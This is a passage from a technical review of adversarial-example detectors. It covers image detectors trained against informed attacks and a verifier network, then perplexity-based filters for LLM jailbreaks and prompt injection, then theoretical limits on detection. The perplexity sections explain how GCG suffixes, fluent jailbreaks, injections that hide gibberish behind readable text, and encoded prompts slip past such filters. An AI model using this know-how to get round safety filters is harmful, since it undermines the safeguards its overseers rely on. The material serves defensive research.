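A learned detector can train on informed attacks as well as ordinary ones, as Metzen and colleagues showed in 2017. Against their ordinary detector, an informed version of BIM brought detection close to chance while keeping the classifier's accuracy below 30%. They then trained a new detector, generating new attacks against its current state at every step. Its accuracy stayed above 70% however the attacker balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner's retest appears to cover only the ordinary detector, so it doesn't refute this result.

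Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report much larger gains. They trained six image networks as detectors on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet. All had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary PGD, but it almost always fell to about 0 against attacks that also targeted the detector. After further training on such attacks, the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in every test, and at a 5% false positive rate, no more than 6% of attacks that targeted the detector succeeded.

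There is reason to doubt these last figures. Lapid and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they raised the perturbation limit, and up to 17% of attacks succeeded in some of these tests at other limits. An attacker with a higher limit can still use every smaller perturbation, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the limit rises. If the measured attack gets weaker, its search is missing adversarial examples that exist.

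The attacker's loss also fell to zero within a few steps before the extra training, but afterwards it levelled off early at a much higher value. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but it could equally mean that the search got stuck, as happened in the informed test of the LID detector. Metzen and colleagues had written that the weak regions remaining in their own detector might likewise become irregular and hard for gradient-based attacks to find. Either way, attacks become harder, but if the weak regions are only harder to find, a better search could still find them.

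### A verifier for the classifier's answer

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, apply this kind of training to a detector with a very simple output. They keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to recognise the original class of attacked images. The score is

A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If an attack makes the classifier label a dog as a cat, and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 5%, the score is 0.95. The formula is the same as for softmax confidence, but the probability comes from a different network. For each predicted class, the defender sets the threshold at the score that 5% of benign images exceed, so setting it requires no attack examples.

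The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For each training image, seven steps of PGD search for a perturbation of at most 8/255 that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong label, makes the verifier mislabel the image, and makes the classifier's activations resemble those of benign images in the wrong class. For this last goal, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 activations per class that best separate its benign images from successful attacks. The typical values of these activations form the class's signature, which is used only during training. The verifier then learns to give the correct label for both the original and the altered image, while another term in its loss keeps its predictions for benign images close to the classifier's.

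#### How many informed attacks it catches

The tests use only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and only attacks that produced the chosen wrong label. Every attacker knows the verifier and tries to lower its score.

| Dataset | Attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives | Accepted at the chosen thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
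| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 79.1 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 57.2 |
| | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 | 64.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | PGD, L-infinity | 80.8 | 24.8 | 41.7 | 56.9 |
| | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 | 71.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 79.9 | 29.0 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 | 87.9 | 47.2 | 62.0 | 37.6 |

*Results in percent, averaged over three training runs, from Vashagh and Razavi-Far. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.*

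On CIFAR-10, 57% of informed L-infinity attacks get past the verifier. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries two images has about an 82% chance of getting at least one through. The verifier still performs far better than the other detectors in the paper (see the next table).

Results were almost the same for two other L-infinity attacks that the verifier hadn't trained on: a self-tuning version of PGD and a refinement of AutoAttack examples. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that the verifier has learned something these attacks share. But the test is fairly easy, because both attacks use the same limit as the training attack and a very similar search.

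The results for the L2 attack are very different. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that flags 5% of benign images flags only 2.7% of these attacks, so at the low false-alarm rates a defender would use, adversarial images look more normal than benign ones. The AUC of 64.5% does not show this because it also counts thresholds with far more false alarms.

The limit of 3.0 on the L2 distance may be part of the explanation. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of only 1.7, so the L2 attack can go well beyond anything in the verifier's training. STL-10 images have 96 × 96 pixels. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept that size, the L-infinity limit allows an L2 distance of 5.2, and the L2 attack is the more restricted of the two. This would explain why STL-10 is the only dataset where the verifier detects the L2 attack better than it detects PGD.

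The verifier's lower accuracy also helps the attacker. On benign CIFAR-10 images, the verifier is 85.7% accurate and the classifier 93.4%, so they must disagree on at least 7.7% of the images. Flagging every disagreement would exceed the permitted 5% false-alarm rate, so the detector has to let some pass. When an attacker makes the classifier label a dog as a cat, it can therefore often be enough for the verifier to give "cat" a modest probability, even if "cat" isn't its top prediction.

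#### The same test for older scores

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four other detectors directly, each through its own score:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1 (57.2) | 80.8 (56.9) | 79.9 (51.3) |
| Softmax confidence | 2.7 (99.4) | 9.1 (97.2) | 1.6 (99.9) |
| Energy | 1.9 (99.3) | 7.0 (97.0) | 1.2 (99.9) |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.6 (100.0) | 16.2 (97.0) | 11.8 (99.7) |
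| Logistic regression on activations | 3.0 (98.0) | 8.3 (98.6) | 37.0 (100.0) |

*AUC in percent under informed L-infinity attacks, with the share of attacks accepted in brackets, from Vashagh and Razavi-Far.*

Between 97% and 100% of the attacks got past the older detectors. These detectors' AUCs are far below 50% because the attacks continued until the adversarial images had scores that looked more normal than those of most benign images. For example, confidence was higher than it usually is for a benign image.

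Reversing the thresholds would catch many of these examples, but it wouldn't make the scores secure. An attacker who knew about the reversal could stop once the score reached the middle of the benign range. For the same reason, an AUC of 1% isn't necessarily worse for a defender than one of 50%. The share of attacks accepted is more useful here.

The Mahalanobis score in this comparison ignores correlations between activations, so it is weaker than Lee and colleagues' version, which also combines layers. LID was not tested. The two scores that take the least compute, confidence and energy, were attacked in their standard form, so their failure is hard to dispute.

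Only the verifier had trained on informed attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that checking one network with another is better in itself. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing this training lowers the verifier's AUC from 81.7% to 0.98%, and 99.8% of attacks get past it. This makes sense because a verifier without this training is nearly a copy of the classifier, so its score is close to ordinary softmax confidence.

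The signatures slightly hurt detection. Training without them raised the AUC against PGD from 79.1% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and lowered the share of attacks accepted from 57% to 51%. Nearly all of the resistance to informed attacks therefore comes from training against such attacks. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on benign images, clearly on CIFAR-10 and a little on SVHN.

### What each design needs

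| Design | Attack examples for training | Extra work per input | Access to the classifier when in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra adversarial class | yes | almost none | replaces the classifier |
| Separate binary network | yes | one pass through a second network | none |
| Subnetwork on a hidden layer | yes | a small network | activations |
| Feature squeezing | no | one classifier run per simplified copy | predictions |
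| MagNet | no | an autoencoder, and another classifier run to compare predictions | predictions |
| ENAD | yes, to set the weights | three detectors at four layers | activations |
| Verifier | yes, made against the verifier during training | one pass through a second network | predicted label |

Feature squeezing and MagNet suit a defender who has no attack examples or can only query the classifier. They can still depend on attacks indirectly if the defender uses attack results to choose the simplifications. Feature squeezing also doesn't require training an autoencoder, but the classifier must run again on every simplified copy.

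Learned detectors use most of their computing time before deployment. Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes because training on informed attacks took so long. In use, the verifier and classifier together take about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image. ENAD takes about as long as its three component detectors together, of which the support vector machine is the slowest.

A detector that relies on activations can also become useless if the classifier is replaced, because activations in one network have no fixed correspondence to those in another.

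### Moving a detector to another network

A month before *Learning to Verify*, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposed a way to reuse such a detector. The detector takes activations from four stages of the classifier and turns each set into a vector of 128 numbers. A small graph network then links the vectors by similarity, passes information between them, and returns a single probability that the input is adversarial.

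When a new classifier replaces the old one, the graph network stays fixed. The method trains new conversions from the new classifier's activations to vectors, along with small networks that correct each vector by at most 0.1 per component. The correction uses the old classifier's corresponding vector for the same input as a reference, so the old classifier has to keep running after it is replaced.

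Without this adaptation, the old detector had a mean AUC of 29.9% on the new classifier, so it usually scored benign inputs as more adversarial than adversarial ones. With adaptation, the mean AUC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The gain over training from scratch was largest when moving from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a different family of networks, where the AUC was 85.0% compared with 78.1%. With only 1% of the usual training data, however, training from scratch was better on average, at 78.9% compared with 76.4%.

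All these AUCs are surprisingly high for attackers who target both the classifier and the detector. GraphRectify trains only on ordinary PGD. Under the same perturbation limit of 8/255, the logistic regression on activations in *Learning to Verify* fell to an AUC of 3.0% on CIFAR-10. Lapid and colleagues allowed twice that limit, and most of their detectors fell to an AUC of about 0 before they were trained on informed attacks.

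The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Vashagh and Razavi-Far add the two goals with equal weight, whereas Lapid and colleagues use attacks that keep progress on one goal from undoing progress on the other. With the simple sum, an attack can mostly make an already wrong label more certain instead of evading the detector. The results fit this explanation. GraphRectify's AUC rises from 83.6% for a single-step attack to 87.4% for one with 20 steps and 91.2% for one with 100, even though more steps should help an attacker evade the detector. Repeating the tests with the attacks that Lapid and colleagues used would show how much of the 87.7% remains.

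## Perplexity as a single score for text prompts

Most of the detectors so far inspect images. For text, the best-known single score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of writing. Defenders use it mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

Attacks on text prompts are defined more loosely than attacks on images. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't usually check the text that goes into a language model, so an attacker has little reason to keep a change small. The paper limits the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, count a prompt as an attack if it was intended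 as one, so their detection rates include attacks that would have failed anyway.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The perplexity of a text x with t tokens is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If four tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/20, the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,600, or about 6.3. The model would have scored about the same if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens each time. If the last token had a probability of 1/20,000 instead, the perplexity would be about 36.

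Most perplexity filters were built to stop greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG picks tokens for their effect on the chatbot's answer, and its objective doesn't reward grammar or sense. The resulting string is usually gibberish, so a language model gives nearly every token in it a very low probability.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that values from different language models aren't comparable, so a defender who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again.

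### One threshold, then a classifier

Alon and Kamfonas computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. They used GCG to make 1,407 attack prompts, added 79 human-written jailbreaks, and collected about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some benign prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, and Alon and Kamfonas concluded that a perplexity threshold alone would risk too many false positives.

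They therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, perplexity and prompt length in tokens, using LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Length helps because a GCG prompt is a whole request plus a long suffix, while many of the benign prompts with extreme perplexities were very short. The classifier can learn to flag high perplexity only in longer prompts. Like the logistic regression on LID scores, it learns this rule from labelled attacks.

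Their main measure is F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall: 5PR/(4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. They don't report false positive rates, but one can estimate them from the F2 scores and the test set, which had 359 working GCG prompts, 23 human-written jailbreaks and about 26,000 benign prompts.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG only | GCG prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
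|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3 | 87.0 | nearly all | about 1% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2 | 91.6 | about 93% | about 0.2% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2 | 99.1 | 98.9% | under 0.01% |

*F2 in percent, from Alon and Kamfonas. The last column and the first two entries for GCG prompts caught are estimates from the F2 scores, assuming that neither threshold caught any human-written jailbreaks.*

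A false positive rate of 0.2% is low compared with most of the image detectors. The plain threshold looks worse when judged by the share of its alarms that are false, because attacks are rare. At a threshold of 400, that share was about four in ten, even though GCG prompts made up more than 1% of the test set, and it would be higher in traffic with fewer attacks. The classifier wrongly flagged only one or two benign prompts.

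The benign data may make all three detectors look better than they are. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from one collection of written instructions, and only 4% were messages people had typed to GPT-4. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that they would need data closer to real use.

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. The paper's text describes these as its only misses, but the results table also lists four missed GCG prompts. Adding prompt length solved the problem of short, odd benign prompts, but it couldn't help detect attacks that have both the perplexity and length of ordinary prompts.

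### Whole prompts and windows

A long request can lower the perplexity of the whole prompt enough to hide an adversarial suffix. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 20,000, the whole prompt scores about 630. If the request has 180 tokens at the same perplexity, the prompt scores only about 40. Jain and colleagues therefore tested both a filter that scores the whole prompt and one that splits it into ten-token windows and flags the prompt if any window scores too high. The windowed filter would still measure a perplexity of about 20,000 in the longer prompt.

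They tested five open chat models and set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. This deliberately lets plain harmful requests through, so the filters only have to detect the suffixes. At most 1% of GCG prompts got past either filter on any model.

To measure the cost to benign users, Jain and colleagues ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chatbots:

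| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

*Benign prompts flagged, in percent, calculated from the pass rates in Jain and colleagues.*

They consider dropping about one in ten benign prompts untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them. A higher threshold might have reduced the false positives with little loss of detection, since gibberish tends to score high, but they don't report detection rates at other thresholds.

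The windowed filter is more likely to flag a benign prompt when the prompt is long, because each window is another chance of a false alarm. If every benign window independently had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a benign prompt with 20 windows would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further than windows by trying to identify the individual tokens that belong to an attack.

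Jain and colleagues also tested informed attackers, who tried to keep perplexity low. The windowed filter still caught 68–83% of their prompts, and the attacks lost much of their effect. Image detectors usually do much worse against informed attackers. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of searching over text, where each change replaces a whole token and an attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computing as one on images. They left open whether better search methods would change this, and fluent attacks now evade the filter.

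### Strange benign prompts and fluent harmful ones

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is to one language model, and plenty of harmless text is unusual. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. A short phrase gives the model little or no context for its predictions, and GPT-2 returned no valid perplexity for one-token prompts such as "yes". Text in languages that are rare in the training data scores high because the model has had little chance to learn them.

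A single typing error can raise a sentence's perplexity above a detection threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The second score would exceed the threshold of 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

These errors affect some users more than others. A filter with an average false positive rate of 5% might flag almost no benign prompts written in standard English prose, but a large share of those that are in a rare language or contain code. Rephrasing may not help the users who write such prompts, because their next prompt will probably score high for the same reason.

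A harmful prompt in ordinary prose, such as a request for dangerous instructions, can be as grammatical and predictable as a request for a recipe, and its perplexity will then be just as low.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding checks to chatbots, includes scores for detecting each kind of attack. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the first computes the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end separately, and flags values above about 1,846. It catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and wrongly flags 0.04% of benign ones. But the threshold is the second-lowest score among those 50 prompts, so catching 49 of them was guaranteed.

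The second score divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so here low perplexity is suspicious. A prompt of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 100, above the default threshold of about 90. This score catches 31% of a broader set of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of benign prompts, many of which resemble the long instructions that developers write for chatbots. NVIDIA warns that both scores produce many more false positives on code and on languages other than English.

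### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Even attacks that contain gibberish seem able to get past a perplexity filter in some settings. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. With a perplexity filter in place on Gemini 2.0, three automated attacks not designed to evade it still succeeded about 65%, 98% and almost 100% of the time. The published example of the attack with the 98% success rate is a long readable instruction followed by a short string of unrelated words and numbers. The readable part may have lowered the overall perplexity enough to hide the string.

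Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The paper reports this as 3,000 records because it counts each prompt for six models and five thresholds, but with only 100 prompts, the true detection rate for such prompts could be as high as about 3%. They report that the jailbreaks scored at or below the benign range, and that no threshold could catch them without also rejecting most benign prompts. They didn't run the filter on gibberish to check that their settings could detect anything.

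Adversarial text can also have lower perplexity than clean text, a reversal also seen with dropout variance for images. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity on documents altered to make a model that consults them give unhelpful answers. For each of three question sets, it used Llama-2-7B to compute the perplexity of between 236 and 275 adversarial documents and nearly 500 clean ones. The AUC was 54.8% and 76.0% on two sets of general questions, but 19.7% on financial ones, where the adversarial documents averaged a perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. Flagging low perplexity instead would wrongly flag the most fluent clean documents.

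*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) examines what can still be detected when average perplexity is useless. The study compared 1,012 prompts carrying machine-optimised suffixes from five attacks, most of them designed to produce fluent text, with 1,012 benign prompts chosen to have a similar range of perplexities. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC of 46–51% on six chat models. Matching the two groups guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show how well the score works on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filter for each model reached 77–91%, which means that many suffixes still contained short stretches of high perplexity.

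Their own score looks for a lasting change within the prompt. At each token they compute the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. They subtract the median entropy over the chatbot's fixed instructions and divide by a measure of its spread, which gives a standardised value Z. A running total then adds up these values but never falls below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

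The prompt's score is the highest value its running total reaches. Twenty tokens in a row with Z = 0.5 raise the total from 0 to 10, while a single token with Z = 4 adds only 4. A filter that used the highest single Z value would instead score the single token higher.

This score had an AUC of 82–91% and matched or beat the best windowed filter on five of the six models. The running total seems to matter more than entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues summed the tokens' negative log probabilities, which perplexity averages, the AUC on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 87.8% to 91.8%. Perplexity therefore loses useful information by averaging, much as Lorenz and colleagues argued about LID.

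False positives remain a problem. On LLaMA-2-7B, the entropy score's best F1 was 82%, and about 20% of its alarms were false. These figures imply that it flagged roughly one in five benign prompts. Under the normal model from the first section, an AUC of 88% would mean detecting only about 25% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. But the benign prompts were deliberately difficult and included questions in many languages.

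A different single score works well on the narrower task of detecting prompts disguised by a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, which perplexity alone doesn't separate clearly from ordinary prompts. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Common words often get a single token, while encoded text breaks into many short ones. A passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple letter-shifting cipher, so the score fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

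With thresholds between 2.7 and 2.9, the score was more than 99% accurate on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. It needs only the tokeniser that splits up the text, not a language model. But it fails on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan propose using a second tokeniser to recognise such scripts first. The encoded prompts were also ordinary prompts rather than attacks, so the accuracy measures how well the score recognises encoding. The score would also flag harmless Base64 pasted in by a programmer.

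## What theory says about any detector

Each score so far started from a guess about what attacks disturb. For a fixed attack, the best possible score is a single number that statistical theory can identify without guessing. The harder results concern attackers who choose their examples after learning how the detector works.

### The best score for a fixed attack

Let P be the distribution of benign inputs and Q the distribution of the inputs that one particular attack produces. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an input x under each, the likelihood ratio is

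Λ(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The likelihood ratio Λ(x) is high for inputs that the attack produces much more often than ordinary use does. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging x when Λ(x) exceeds a threshold t gives the highest detection rate possible at the resulting false positive rate.

The proof is short. Compare the ratio detector with a rival whose false positive rate is no higher. Let A be the set of inputs that only the ratio detector flags, and B the set that only the rival flags. Since q > t·p everywhere in A and q ≤ t·p everywhere in B,

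Q(B) ≤ t·P(B) ≤ t·P(A) ≤ Q(A)

The middle step holds because the rival detector has at most as many false positives as the one it would replace. Switching to the rival therefore loses at least as many detections as it gains.

So using one number doesn't in itself make a detector weak. The best an auxiliary classifier can do with 26 LID estimates is compute the likelihood ratio Λ of those 26 values and compare it with a threshold. If it trains on equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs, it should ideally return the probability Λ/(1 + Λ), which rises with Λ. The classifier's advantage over a hand-made score is that it learns about Q from examples.

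Even the likelihood ratio can't fully separate distributions that overlap. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most this distance, a general rule that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies to detecting machine-written text. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of poisoned memories in AI assistants, proves that a likelihood-ratio rule reaches this limit. The limit applies to every score, because computing a score from x can only discard information. In the normal model from the first section, an AUC of 99% corresponds to a distance of 0.90. A detector that uses only that score and has 1% false positives therefore can't catch more than 91% of attacks, and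 the best such detector catches 83%.

### Why LID need not be the likelihood ratio

A defender can compute LID from benign data alone, but the likelihood ratio Λ has Q in its numerator, so it changes with the attack. A threshold on LID is optimal against a given attack only if Λ rises whenever LID rises, and no theorem guarantees this for image classifiers.

LID also doesn't capture much of what the denominator measures. If all of an input's neighbours were ten times farther away, the LID estimate would be the same, because it depends only on the ratios between their distances. But on a ten-dimensional surface, the density of benign data would be lower by a factor of ten billion. Unless the attack's density fell by the same factor, two inputs with equal LIDs would have very different likelihood ratios.

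### One threshold against two attacks

Suppose that a score s follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of three groups. Its mean is 0 for benign inputs, 3 for attack A and −3 for attack B. Against A alone, ln Λ = 3s − 4.5, which rises with s, so flagging high scores is optimal. Against B alone, ln Λ = −3s − 4.5, and the defender should flag low scores. If half the attacks are of each kind,

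Λ = e^(−4.5) · cosh(3s)

which grows as s moves away from 0 in either direction. The best detector then flags scores at both extremes:

| Rule, at 1% false positives | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag s above 2.33 | 75 | 0 |
| Flag s below −2.33 | 0 | 75 |
| Flag s above 2.58 or below −2.58 | 66 | 66 |

*Detection rate in percent, calculated from the normal distributions above.*

The rule that is best against A catches about one in 20 million examples from B. On an even mix of the two attacks, s has an AUC of exactly 50%, although the distance from benign inputs to the mix is 0.81. The values of s contain enough information to detect the mix, but not with a single threshold. One number is still enough if the defender replaces s with its absolute value, which lowers detection of each attack by nine points. Dropout variance reversed direction in this way when the attack changed, and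 so did the LID detector on ImageNet.

The two-sided rule still fails against an attacker who knows it and aims for scores near 0.

### When the attacker chooses the distribution

*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) works out the best guarantee for recognising where an image came from when the defender picks a rule and the attacker then picks the worst distribution for it. The largest gap the defender can guarantee between the two acceptance rates equals the total variation distance to the closest distribution the attacker can produce. The proof allows attackers to mix their methods at random.

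In the example, an attacker limited to A and B does best by mixing them evenly, which lowers the guaranteed gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate from 0.87 (against A alone) to 0.81. If the attacker can also produce examples whose scores follow the benign distribution, the gap is zero for every rule based on s.

Sometimes the attacker can match the whole input distribution, not just one score. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) studies lists of independent, normally distributed numbers. A key strategy for the attacker is to ignore the defender's test, even when the attacker knows it, and change the numbers so that they still look like independent normal draws. For example, rotating the list, as a vector, by a fixed angle leaves its distribution unchanged, so no test can detect the rotation. With 3,072 numbers, a one-degree rotation can move the vector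 an L2 distance of about 1.

Images give the attacker less freedom. An attack that matched the benign distribution exactly would have to turn pictures of one class into ordinary-looking pictures of another, and two such pictures are rarely within a small ε of each other. How closely a real attack can match that distribution is unknown, so these formulas don't yield a number for CIFAR-10. A theorem by Florian Tramèr avoids this problem by considering individual inputs instead of distributions.

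### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) treats the classifier and detector as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust at distance ε for a benign input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either returns the same label or rejects. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of benign inputs for which it is robust. A plain classifier can't reject, so its robust accuracy at ε is the share of benign inputs for which every input within ε gets the correct label.

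The theorem states that a detector with a given robust accuracy at ε yields a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The classifier handles an input z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label. If there is none, return a random label.

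To prove it, take a benign input x for which the detector is robust at ε, and let z be any input within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

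So x′ is also within ε of x, and since the detector accepts x′, its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε. Its accuracy on benign inputs is at least as high as the detector's, since it copies every label that the detector returns.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose a picture of a cat lies at 0 and ε is 1. The detector returns "cat" between −0.2 and 0.2, rejects everything else up to a distance of 1, and returns "dog" beyond that. The search covers all points within 0.5 of the input. For an input at 0.5, it covers 0 to 1 and can find only "cat", but at 0.7 it covers 0.2 to 1.2 and might find "dog".

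Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender writes each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message. In Tramèr's analogy, benign inputs are the valid messages and the perturbation is the bit flips.

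The proof applies to any detector, whether it uses one LID estimate, 26 of them, or a trained network. The construction requires no new training data, but its search makes the classifier too slow to use. On a CIFAR-10 image with 256 levels per pixel value, an L-infinity search radius of 4/255 can contain 9^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

The theorem allows unlimited computation, so known limits on all classifiers carry over to detectors. For example, on some tasks a classifier can't have both high accuracy on benign inputs and high robust accuracy at ε. Detectors for those tasks face the same trade-off at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2, which appears to be a slip.) Results showing only that a robust classifier is hard to compute don't carry over.

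### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector classifies z, then searches within ε/2 of z for an input with a different label. It rejects z if it finds one and otherwise returns the label of z.

Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 for x, but the detector accepts a misclassified input z within ε of x. Then the classifier gives every input within ε/2 of z the same wrong label as z, and every input within ε/2 of x the correct label. The midpoint between x and z is in both groups, which is a contradiction.

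Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but its proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a point always exists under L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, but not always under L0. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no image is within 1.5 changed pixels of both. The original theorem needs only the triangle inequality.

In the converse, the detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label everywhere within ε/2 of it, so the detector's accuracy on benign inputs also falls, to the classifier's robust accuracy.

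### Fourteen detectors checked against the theorem

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. If a detector's claim implies a classifier far better than anyone has built, there is reason to doubt the claim. He applied this test to 14 detectors, chosen partly because their papers gave error rates that he could convert. An AUC alone wasn't enough. When a paper didn't report robust accuracy directly, he used the bound

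robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false positive rate − miss rate − classification error

This can count the same image twice, so the papers' real claims may be stronger. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims imply a classifier well beyond the state of the art. The exceptions are a statistical test by Roth and colleagues and a feature-attribution detector by Jha and colleagues. One of the largest gaps is for a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues. Its claims imply 75% robust accuracy with detection at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45.

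| Detector | Dataset | ε | Claimed with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
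| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67 | 54 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30 | 55 |

*Robust accuracy in percent, from Tramèr. The claimed figures are lower bounds.*

Tramèr's reference list confirms that the entry for Ma and colleagues refers to the LID paper. He doesn't explain which of its results the 99% comes from. The paper's main tables contain only AUCs, so the figure may come from the informed attack that failed on every MNIST image. The comparison for Hendrycks and Gimpel is only approximate, because they tested on the smaller Tiny-ImageNet.

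One MNIST claim is implausible even without the theorem. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* tested informed attacks with L2 changes of up to 8.9 and reported missing at most 5% of them at a 20% false positive rate. As Tramèr points out, 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit. An attacker with that limit could usually submit a picture of a different digit.

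Many of the papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr's audit treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Some of them, such as the LID paper, made no such general claim. For these papers, the audit shows how implausible the worst-case reading is, but it doesn't show that the reported measurements were wrong.

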